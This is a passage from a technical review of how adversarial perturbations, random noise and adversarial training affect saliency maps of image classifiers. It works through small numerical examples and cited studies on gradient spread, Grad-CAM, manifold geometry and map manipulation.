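| Dutta and Zhang | Invisible patch | Grad-CAM | Position of the peak | Outside the patch in about 70% of cases |

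A saliency map can change under attack even when the network's gradients do not, if the class being explained changes. Consider a linear classifier with four pixels, whose weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0 for panda and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for gibbon. Because the classifier is linear, no attack can alter either class's map. But if an attack turns the prediction from panda to gibbon, the spatial entropy of the predicted class's map rises from 0.81 bits to the maximum of 2. A study that always explained the predicted class would report this as scattering, and an attack from gibbon to panda would appear to sharpen the map. Explaining the same class before and after the attack avoids this problem. Kotyan and Vargas did so, and their result for the pixel attack depended on which class they held fixed.

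The map method determines which changes are visible. Fine speckle can raise the entropy of a plain gradient map, but Grad-CAM and occlusion maps are too coarse to show it. If attacks mostly add speckle, that would explain why entropy rose on SqueezeNet while the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-10 stayed in place, though none of these studies measured all three kinds of map on the same images.

Attacks also differ in when they stop. Targeted gradient ascent ends once the prediction flips, while FGSM always takes its full step. In the SqueezeNet table, targeted gradient ascent has the smallest rise, as would be expected if the size of the perturbation drives the effect. This is at most weak evidence, because the comparison includes only one attack of each kind and has no common scale for their perturbation sizes.

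A map's entropy can also rise without a visible change. If the map is already nearly even, a rise of 0.2 bits may be invisible once the display routine has divided by the brightest pixel. The "no visible change" in Gu and Tresp's work is therefore compatible with a rise as large as the one on SqueezeNet, and checking whether one occurred would require measuring the entropy of their maps.

Random noise can also rearrange a gradient map, whether or not it causes a misclassification. Neither Yap and colleagues nor Kotyan and Vargas report maps of images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so some of the scattering they observed might appear under any perturbation of that strength.

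## Why a small perturbation can spread the gradient

As the linear examples earlier showed, an attack cannot change a given class's saliency map if the scores are linear in the pixel values. For that map to spread, the gradient itself has to change between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x+\delta$. For a smooth score the change is approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) \approx \nabla S(x) + H\delta$$

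where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. It records how much each pixel's derivative changes when any pixel changes, so it measures the curvature of the score.

### Units that switch on and off

In a ReLU network the curvature is all in the kinks. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, note that the linear approximation of such a network is exact as long as the same units stay on. Take a score with two units and four pixels:

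$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - 0.1)$$

| | Clean image | After adding 0.02 to every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.5, 0.5, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Input to first ReLU | 1 | 1.04 |
| Input to second ReLU | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Score | 1 | 1.06 |
| Saliency map | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Spatial entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Effective pixel count | 2 | 4 |

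The score rises by only 6%, but the map becomes perfectly even because the second unit has switched on. The Hessian at the clean image is zero, so the formula above would predict no change in the map. For ReLU networks, the formula is therefore only a guide. The change depends on how many units are close enough to their thresholds for the perturbation to switch them.

An attack that followed this score's gradient would not change the last two pixels, because their derivatives are exactly zero. Zero derivatives are rare in a real network, and FGSM moves a pixel by the full step size even when its derivative is tiny, so a dense attack reaches units all over the image.

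The example needs both units. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, analyse a model with only one, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, and find that a perturbation changes each derivative by the relative amount

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If the perturbation moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed length, that sum grows with the number of pixels, which is how they explain why gradients on large images are so easy to change. But the gradient changes by the same proportion at every pixel, so this model's map gets brighter or dimmer without changing shape, and its spatial entropy stays the same. To spread the map, a model needs several units that have different weights and respond to the perturbation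 by different amounts.

Curvature also doesn't explain why the map should become more even rather than less, since removing the 0.02 switches the second unit off and halves the effective pixel count. The bias towards spread plausibly arises because a dense perturbation switches units everywhere, which adds changes to the gradient that have little to do with the subject. Adding roughly even changes to an uneven map makes it more even, as the faint background did to the focused sixteen-pixel map. If this is right, attacks should raise entropy most for maps that start out focused, and hardly at all for maps that already resemble noise. A localised perturbation should mainly affect units that take in the altered pixels, which fits the bright spots that Kotyan and Vargas saw at those pixels.

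### Probability maps near a decision boundary

Maps of a class probability can spread for another reason, which needs no curvature in the class scores. Differentiating $\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$ and multiplying by $P_c$ gives the probability gradient introduced earlier, $P_c \left( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \right)$. Since the probabilities add up to one, we can also write it as a sum of comparisons between class $c$ and each of the others:

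$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \nabla S_c - \nabla S_k \right)$$

The gradient weights each comparison by the other class's probability. On a clean panda photograph, the small remaining probability may be divided among many classes. Near the boundary with "gibbon", nearly all the probability not assigned to panda belongs to gibbon, so the panda map contains the evidence for both animals.

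Suppose an image has three pixels and a classifier has three classes with linear scores. The gradients of the scores are (2, 0, 0) for panda, (0, 1, 1) for gibbon and (0, −1, −1) for koala. In the table, each panda map is scaled to sum to one.

| Image | Probabilities of panda, gibbon, koala | Class-score map | Probability map | Entropy of probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
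| Near the boundary | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.245, 0.245 | 1.49 bits |

On the clean image, the gibbon and koala classes make equal and opposite contributions to the gradient, which cancel. Near the decision boundary, nothing cancels the gibbon contribution, so the pixels that affect the gibbon score appear bright in the saliency map.

Mixing can also narrow a map. If panda and three other classes each depend on a different pixel, a clean image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a panda map with 1.79 bits of entropy. At 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 1.14 bits because two pixels now hold most of the gradient. With only two classes, the scaled map doesn't change as the image nears the boundary, because it depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores. Whether nearing the boundary scatters a probability map therefore depends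 on which classes compete and which pixels affect their scores.

The same arithmetic applies to Grad-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before negative totals are discarded, a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a combination of the class-score maps, with the other classes' maps subtracted from the explained class's. In one of its examples, this subtraction keeps a boxer dog out of another class's map.

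None of this applies directly to the usual saliency map, because the gradient of a class score contains no probabilities. In the table, the class-score map is identical for both images. If Yap and colleagues differentiated class scores in the usual way, mixing cannot explain the higher entropy they measured on SqueezeNet. Mixing could contribute to the diffuse maps of Kotyan and Vargas, whose formulas use probabilities.

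High-confidence attacks offer a way to tell mixing from curvature. With two classes, the probability gradient is $P_c(1-P_c)$ times the difference between the score gradients. That factor falls from 0.25 at the boundary to about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% sure of the wrong class, so an unscaled probability map becomes roughly 250 times fainter. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest class scores for methods such as Grad-CAM, although they generally prefer probabilities. The true class may also stop being the main competitor, and its evidence then fades from the scaled map. Curvature would not cause this fading. An attack that goes further past the boundary usually has to change the image more, which switches more units. Mixing would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the interquartile range,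 calculated from changes in probability, is a poor guide to high-confidence attacks.

### Leaving the set of natural images

Another explanation is that attacks push images away from the set of natural photographs, into regions where training has done little to keep gradients orderly. Natural photographs are a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. Researchers often model the set of natural photographs as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At each image, the surface's tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look natural.

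Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, split gradients into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. They could do this exactly for artificial handwritten digits, which a generator produced from ten numbers per image. The images have 1,024 pixels, so about 0.1 of a random vector's length lies in the tangent space ($\sqrt{10/1024}$). The average fraction was 0.31 for an ordinary network's gradient and 0.68 for an adversarially trained network's. Since 0.31 squared is about 0.1, only about a tenth of the ordinary gradient's squared length points towards other plausible digits.

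The part inside the tangent space looked structured. On one image of a 3, it was negative where extra ink would make an 8. The other part consisted of seemingly unrelated spots. In 600 comparisons, people picked the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never picked the other. But Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, so we can infer little about the network from that structure. They also construct a problem on which a classifier makes no errors but nearly half its gradients are at right angles to the surface, which shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee orderly gradients.

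These measurements of gradients on natural-looking images explain why clean maps contain so much speckle. They can explain scattering under attack only if attacks move images off the surface and gradients are more disorderly there.

The evidence that attacks move images off the surface is good. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attacked classifiers of artificial letters, whose surface they knew, and of handwritten characters, whose surface they approximated. In both cases, the attacked image's distance from the surface was almost as large as the perturbation, so the attack had moved the image nearly at a right angle to the surface. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also describes PGD perturbations as mostly off the surface, with a small part along it. In one example, the part off the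 surface was hard to interpret, while the part along it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

But random noise also leaves the surface, because in a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with few. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured the angles for FGSM perturbations on a synthetic dataset of circles, increasing the number of dimensions around them. The last column below gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test.

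| Extra dimensions around the circles | FGSM perturbations within 10° of a right angle to the surface | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attack clearly tends to leave the surface when there are one or ten extra dimensions, but with 500, random noise leaves it at least as reliably. Photographs have many thousands of pixels, so leaving the surface can hardly be what distinguishes an attack from noise. If gradients scatter merely because the image is off the surface, noise should scatter them too.

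There is some evidence that gradients are less stable away from natural images. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) followed closed paths through image space and counted how often units switched, which takes less compute than measuring curvature. For a network trained on handwritten digits, there were fewer switches and smaller gradients near the training images than away from them. But most of each path ran through blends of digits or random images, much further from the data than a typical attack goes. The networks were fully connected, and neither measurement shows how evenly a gradient is spread over the pixels.

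*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function known only on a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen derivatives at right angles to that surface, so in principle the gradient's off-surface part could be anything. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates the theorem but argues that a network's capacity and training constrain these derivatives. Its experiments found them "highly informative", so the off-surface part should not all be treated as noise.

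Attacks that stay on the surface would test this explanation more fairly. If the gradient scatters because the image leaves the surface, the maps of these attacked images should stay about as focused as those of clean images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes such an attack for synthetic data, and Stutz and colleagues produced on-surface attacks for letters, clothing and faces, though they found them much harder to make than ordinary ones.

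### Random noise of the same size

Ghorbani and colleagues tested random noise as a control, which many studies of attacked maps lack. They used a SqueezeNet, the same design that Yap and colleagues attacked, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in the image by 8 out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the saliency map's 1,000 brightest pixels remained in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of 50,176 pixels would share about 2%, so the noise replaced most of the top pixels without erasing the original pattern. It mainly rearranged local patches of brightness and hardly changed the map's overall shape, whereas perturbations designed to alter the map could shift the brightness to another part of the image.

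Other studies find that noise disturbs maps at least as much:

- *SAM* (2020), on how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, compared gradient maps before and after adding Gaussian noise of size 0.1. The rank correlation was about 36 times higher for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ordinary networks' average was at most about 0.03, which means that the noise had almost completely reshuffled the order of the pixels.
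- *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that noise of size 0.03 reorders the pixels "almost arbitrarily" in maps of a network that detects AI-generated images. Those maps came from integrated gradients and two relatives of Grad-CAM.
- The fluctuating pixel that Smilkov and colleagues plotted needed even less. In the passage that Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, reproduces for students, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

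These studies show that noise reorders the pixels of a map, but reordering alone leaves the spatial entropy unchanged, so they do not show whether noise also spreads the map. They do not compare the entropy of maps under a real attack with the entropy under random noise of equal size, for the same photographs and the same explained class.

An attack can switch units on or off that random noise of the same strength would leave unchanged, because small changes in the right direction add up inside a single unit, as they do in the class score, while random ones mostly cancel. For a first-layer unit with 27 inputs and equally large weights, the best direction changes the unit's total input about five times as much as typical noise of the same strength. For a deeper unit that depends on 10,000 numbers, the same reasoning gives a factor of 100. However, the attack only has this advantage on units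 whose most sensitive direction roughly matches its own, and it is designed to change the class scores, regardless of its effect on the map.

Roth and colleagues use the attack direction as a proxy for the direction in which the linear approximation fails most. On CIFAR-10, they found that an ordinary network departs from linearity much more than an adversarially trained one as the perturbation grows. They also found that attacks line up with the directions the network amplifies most. It is reasonable to assume that these directions also have strong curvature, but this isn't guaranteed, because amplification and curvature are different properties.

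### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked the map directly. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and searched for small perturbations that would change the map but not the label. One kind of attack dimmed the map's brightest pixels, and another moved its centre of mass as far as possible. Both were far more effective than random noise of the same size. Every photograph kept its label, and the network's confidence hardly changed. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map was bright on a cloud above the truck.

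The same paper compares, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest with the one that changes the score fastest. The two were close to perpendicular, so the most efficient way to alter a map is generally not the most efficient way to alter the prediction. This isn't evidence of a special opposition between the two directions, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also close to perpendicular.

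*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed finer control over the map. Perturbations could make a photograph of a dog produce the map of a photograph of a cat, or even a map that spelled out a sentence. The experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs on a VGG-16 network, with each of six kinds of heatmap, including the plain gradient. The perturbations were hard to see, and the network gave every photograph the same label as before. The class probabilities, taken together, typically changed by only about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other network designs.

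They trace the effect to curvature. Imagine the surface made up of all images that give the predicted class the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on that turn for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

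$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x, x') \le \beta C\, d(x, x')$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the corner in softplus is. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound becomes useless.

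Smoothing the corners of the ReLUs makes the map steadier. In the four-pixel example, replacing both ReLUs with softplus at $\beta = 10$ gives a clean map of about (1, 1, 0.45, 0.45) and a perturbed map of (1, 1, 0.55, 0.55). The entropy rises from 1.89 to 1.94 bits, compared with 1 to 2 bits for the ReLUs, but the clean map is already nearly even. On real networks, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered much of a photograph's original map by recomputing the manipulated map using softplus with a small $\beta$, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect. Attacking the smoothed maps directly was possible but harder.

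Ghorbani and colleagues don't think such results make saliency maps wrong. Each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity differs between the two images.

### Whether scatter causes the error

A classifier never uses its saliency map to compute its scores, so a scattered map cannot cause a misclassification. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) proposes that adversarial examples disturb the saliency map enough to change the class, and Kotyan and Vargas likewise describe attacks as diverting the network's attention, but these explanations cannot be literally true.

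A scattered map is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a classification error. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. changed maps drastically without causing errors, and a linear classifier can make an error while the map of every class stays fixed.

There is still a real connection, because the change in a score is the sum of the gradient's effects along the whole way from the clean image to the attacked one:

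$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla S(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

In the four-pixel example, the map is (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first half of the perturbation and (1, 1, 1, 1) for the second. If the map had not changed, the score would have risen by 0.04. It rose by 0.06 because two more pixels became sensitive halfway through. Spreading the gradient can therefore make a perturbation more powerful, since the change to previously irrelevant pixels now also affects the score. Whether this helps the attacker depends on which class's score those pixels raise.

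The one-pixel experiments suggest that which units a perturbation reaches matters more than any general distraction it causes. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* took successful attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks and made the same change to a different pixel of the same photograph. The change fooled the networks 33.1% and 31.3% of the time at a neighbouring pixel, which feeds many of the same units, but only 4.9% and 3.1% of the time at a random one.

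## What adversarial training does to the map

A dense attack adds up small sensitivities all over the image, many of them at pixels with little bearing on the class. Adversarial training should remove the sensitivities that help an attacker more than they help the classifier. It sets up a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

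For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss $J$. Ordinary training then handles the outer minimum by adjusting the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on those attacked images. On clean images, a little sensitivity to the grass behind cows can improve accuracy. But an attacker can also tint the background, and if the tint outweighs the natural difference between classes, adversarial training reduces that sensitivity.

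### The L1 argument

A linear classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, shows why the map should become more concentrated. Its score is $w \cdot x$, and it is right when $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive. The worst $L_\infty$ perturbation moves every input number by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers $y\,(w \cdot x)$ by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

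Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, the $L_1$ norm, which statisticians have long used to push small weights to zero. If the attacker has an $L_2$ limit instead, the cost is $\varepsilon$ times the $L_2$ norm, which has no such preference. Take an image with pixels 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and two sets of weights that both give it a score of 1:

| Weights | Cost of $L_\infty$ attack, ε = 0.1 | Cost of $L_2$ attack, ε = 0.1 | Spatial entropy of map |
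|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 bits |
| 1.05, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.184 | 0.115 | 1.66 bits |

The concentrated weights resist the $L_\infty$ attack better, and the spread-out weights resist the $L_2$ attack better.

Adversarial training differs slightly from adding an $L_1$ penalty to ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial term is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin, while a separate penalty continues to apply. On handwritten digits, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An $L_1$ penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient a hundred times smaller, and left the network with over 5% error on its training images.

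Chalasani and colleagues work out which weights adversarial training shrinks. A pixel's strength $a$ is the average amount by which it favours the correct class. The attack shifts the pixel by ε away from that class, leaving a strength of $a - \varepsilon$. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of strength 0.3 still has 0.2 and keeps its weight, but a pixel of strength 0.05 now favours the wrong class, so training drives its weight towards zero. Their theorem covers only single-layer networks, and it applies to groups of features that are independent of the rest within each class, a condition that neighbouring pixels rarely meet.

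Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, as the dataset and the network grow and ε shrinks to zero, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average $L_1$ norm of its input gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The proof does not cover deep networks. It applies to two classes and a close variant of adversarial training, and it requires weight decay of comparable strength.

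### How much more concentrated the maps become

Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training to ordinary training with an $L_1$ penalty on the weights. The table gives the change in the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to an ordinary network and, in brackets, the accuracy lost on clean images.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | $L_1$ penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | +0.06 (0.8 points) | +0.004 (0.4 points) |
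| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +0.06 (4.7 points) | +0.008 (3.4 points) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 (0.57 points) | +0.022 (1.51 points) |

The two methods did about equally well on two tabular datasets, where the classifier was linear. That makes sense, because the weights of a linear classifier are its gradient. A deep network can have many zero weights and still have a gradient spread over the whole image.

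These figures describe integrated gradients, which multiply the gradient by pixel values, rather than the saliency map itself. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports the Gini index of plain gradients, which rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNette network was trained with an ε of 1/255, about 1/25 of the 0.1 used for the other two, so the small rise may be due more to the weak attack than to the larger photographs.

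Lunk and colleagues tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stronger $L_\infty$ training lowered the gradient's $L_1$ norm and raised the share of its values below a fixed threshold. Both would happen if every derivative shrank by the same factor, which would leave the map's shape unchanged. Hoyer sparsity also rose, which is stronger evidence that the shape changed, because it depends on the ratio of the $L_1$ norm to the $L_2$ norm and uniform shrinking does not affect that ratio. Neither training against $L_2$ attacks nor weight decay raised Hoyer sparsity. The difference between $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ training is good support for the $L_1$ argument, which predicts it.

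### Maps that resemble the object

A sparse map can still have its few bright pixels in the background, so the $L_1$ argument does not explain why robust networks' maps look like the object. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradient for each pixel and found, comparing by eye, that adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. Later papers call these perceptually aligned gradients.

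Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the eye with a number. They define the alignment of an image $x$ with its gradient $g$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|_2}$$

For a linear two-class score with no constant term, $g$ is the weight vector, and $\alpha$ is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A more robust classifier of this kind therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image.

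The equality between alignment and distance to the boundary breaks in deep networks. Adding a constant to the score is enough to break it. If an image and the classifier's weights are both (0.6, 0.8), the alignment and the distance are both 1. Adding 0.4 to the score moves the boundary to a distance of 1.4 but leaves the alignment at 1. A ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier with a constant that varies from image to image. With many classes, the boundary also depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, while the alignment uses only one. The gradient may also change between the image and the boundary. Etmann and colleagues found that the connection was stronger in more linear networks.

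Alignment is also an odd measure of whether a map highlights the subject of the image, because it multiplies the gradient by pixel values. In a photo of a black cat on a white sofa, a gradient on the sofa counts for more than an equally large one on the cat.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether robust networks depend more on shape and less on texture. The SmoothGrad maps of robust networks looked sparser and followed contours, though this was again judged by eye. They then repainted test photographs in other artistic styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. The last two columns show each network's accuracy on repainted versions of photographs it had classified correctly.

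| Network | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, under attack | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Weakest $L_\infty$ training | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| Strongest $L_\infty$ training | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Weakest $L_2$ training | 74.1% | 14.3% | 22.5% | 21.1% |

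The underfitted control network shows that lower clean accuracy alone does not produce the gain. But the gain has little relation to robustness. The network given the weakest $L_\infty$ training had almost no defence against attacks, yet it did better on repainted Caltech-256 photographs than the network given the strongest. All the networks misclassify most repainted photographs, so "less dependent on texture" describes them better than "dependent on shape".

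Training against larger attacks does not always improve the maps. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, using $L_2$ attacks of various sizes. The gradient maps followed the lesion more closely as the attack limit ε rose to 4, but noise appeared at 9. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, these limits allow changes of about 2.6 and 5.9 in each colour value on the 0–255 scale.

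The best ε varied from image to image. For one photograph, the map from the network trained at ε = 1 was bright mainly on hairs, and the lesion became the bright area only at higher values of ε. Some robust maps still marked hairs or dark patches, and retraining with a different random seed changed the maps noticeably. Coherence was judged by eye, so "up to 4" is a rough guide for one dataset.

### Off-manifold robustness

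These skin-lesion maps improved under $L_2$ training, which did not make gradients sparser in Lunk and colleagues' experiments, so something other than the $L_1$ penalty must be improving them.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that robust networks are especially insensitive to changes that move an image off the surface of natural images. They call this off-manifold robustness and prove that it is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface. For tiny random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change in the output is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The part of the noise that points off the surface contributes $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. The off-surface share of the noise's effect therefore equals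 the off-surface share of the squared gradient norm.

The theorem is close to a restatement, so we still need to explain why training produces this kind of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a robustness penalty discourages sensitivity equally in every direction, but the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell natural images apart. It needs none off the surface, so giving up sensitivity there does less harm to classification.

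They also distinguish between the signal (the parts of an image that carry information about the class) and the distractor (the rest). An ideal classifier's gradient lies only on the signal. In a task with cats and dogs where backgrounds are unrelated to the label, the classifier's map would be dark everywhere except on the animal. They acknowledge, though, that with many varied classes the background also carries information about the class, and there may be no distractor. The theory therefore does not predict that maps on ImageNet will be confined to the subject.

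One study measured perceptual alignment by comparing each classifier's gradient with the one a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, uses to make noisy pictures more realistic. Alignment was highest at intermediate robustness. Past that point, adversarial training also suppresses sensitivity the classifier needs, which would explain the noisy skin-lesion maps at ε = 9. The effect is partial even in favourable cases. On Bordt and colleagues' artificial digits, more than half of the robust gradient's squared length was still off the surface.

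Recent work has used this idea more than tested it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to make natural-looking changes to images, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator towards a class. The second paper argues that robust gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This can't be fully right for gradients of class scores, because the shared function in Srinivas and Fleuret's argument has no effect on the loss for attacked images either, so adversarial training creates no pressure to remove it.

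### Clearer to people, or more faithful to the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured both human ratings and faithfulness. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network each map came from. A map's faithfulness score is higher when removing the pixels that are brightest in the map damages the network's prediction faster.

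| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 |

People's ratings rose by about a point while faithfulness barely changed. Trust also rose, although the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from the two datasets. Participants wrote that the robust maps were "sharper but incomplete". Adding a small blur inside the robust network raised its ratings further, to 3.33 and 3.14.

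Faithfulness improved for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and the robust networks did much better in Shah and colleagues' retraining test, so adversarial training improved more than the maps' appearance. However, a clear map from a robust classifier is no evidence about what an ordinary classifier of the same design depends on, because the two are different networks.

The same paper reports that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the output, with the score worsening from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. This score is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. A robust network's class scores change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map has become steadier.

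### Using saliency maps to train robust networks

If robust networks have object-centred maps, perhaps information about the object can make a network robust. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by using maps to perturb the training images, which avoids the computation PGD requires. They took a saliency map from another network, the teacher, and shifted each input number by up to 8/255 against the map's sign. Most of the shifts were random early in training, and the map gradually determined more of them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a five-step PGD attack, with maps from guided backpropagation on a ResNet-10 teacher.

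| Training | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary with random noise | 61.2% | 2.6% |
| Maps from an ordinary teacher | 10.9% | 0% |
| Maps from a robust teacher | 63.3% | 3.7% |
| PGD training | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| PGD training with maps from a robust teacher | 80.7% | 62.5% |

On their own, the maps did slightly better than random noise, but only when the teacher was already robust. For datasets with boxes around the objects, Mangla and colleagues used the boxes instead of maps, darkening the inside of each box and brightening the outside. This method uses no information about what the network is sensitive to, and on Tiny ImageNet it again did about as well as noise, scoring 9.8% under the weakest attack compared with 9.5% for noise.

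The small gain on top of PGD training needs to be tested under a stronger attack. In *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018), the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network fell from 49.9% under five steps of PGD to 38.6% under 200. Adding a module that gives more weight to features from the object's location raised the 200-step figure to 40.7%. A penalty for changes in the network's internal features under attack, which doesn't use location, raised it to 43.7%, and the two together raised it to 44.5%. Giving more weight to the object's features seems to help a little, at least in a network that already trains on attacked images.

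A concentrated map cannot guarantee robustness, because the Gini index and the target ratio ignore the size of the gradient. For example, a linear classifier with a weight of 100 on one pixel of the object and zero elsewhere has a perfectly concentrated map, but changing that pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 1. Srinivas and colleagues cite work in which training gradients to look natural increased robustness, but that training constrains much more than where the map is bright.

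### Robust networks' maps under attack

Random noise changes the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of normally trained ones. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found higher structural similarity between their clean and noisy maps on all three datasets, which agrees with the much higher rank correlations reported earlier. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) comes closer to testing maps under attack. It perturbs images of handwritten digits to change the map itself, and trains networks with a penalty on the difference between the clean and perturbed maps. A stronger penalty kept more of the map's brightest quarter of pixels in place, with little effect on accuracy.

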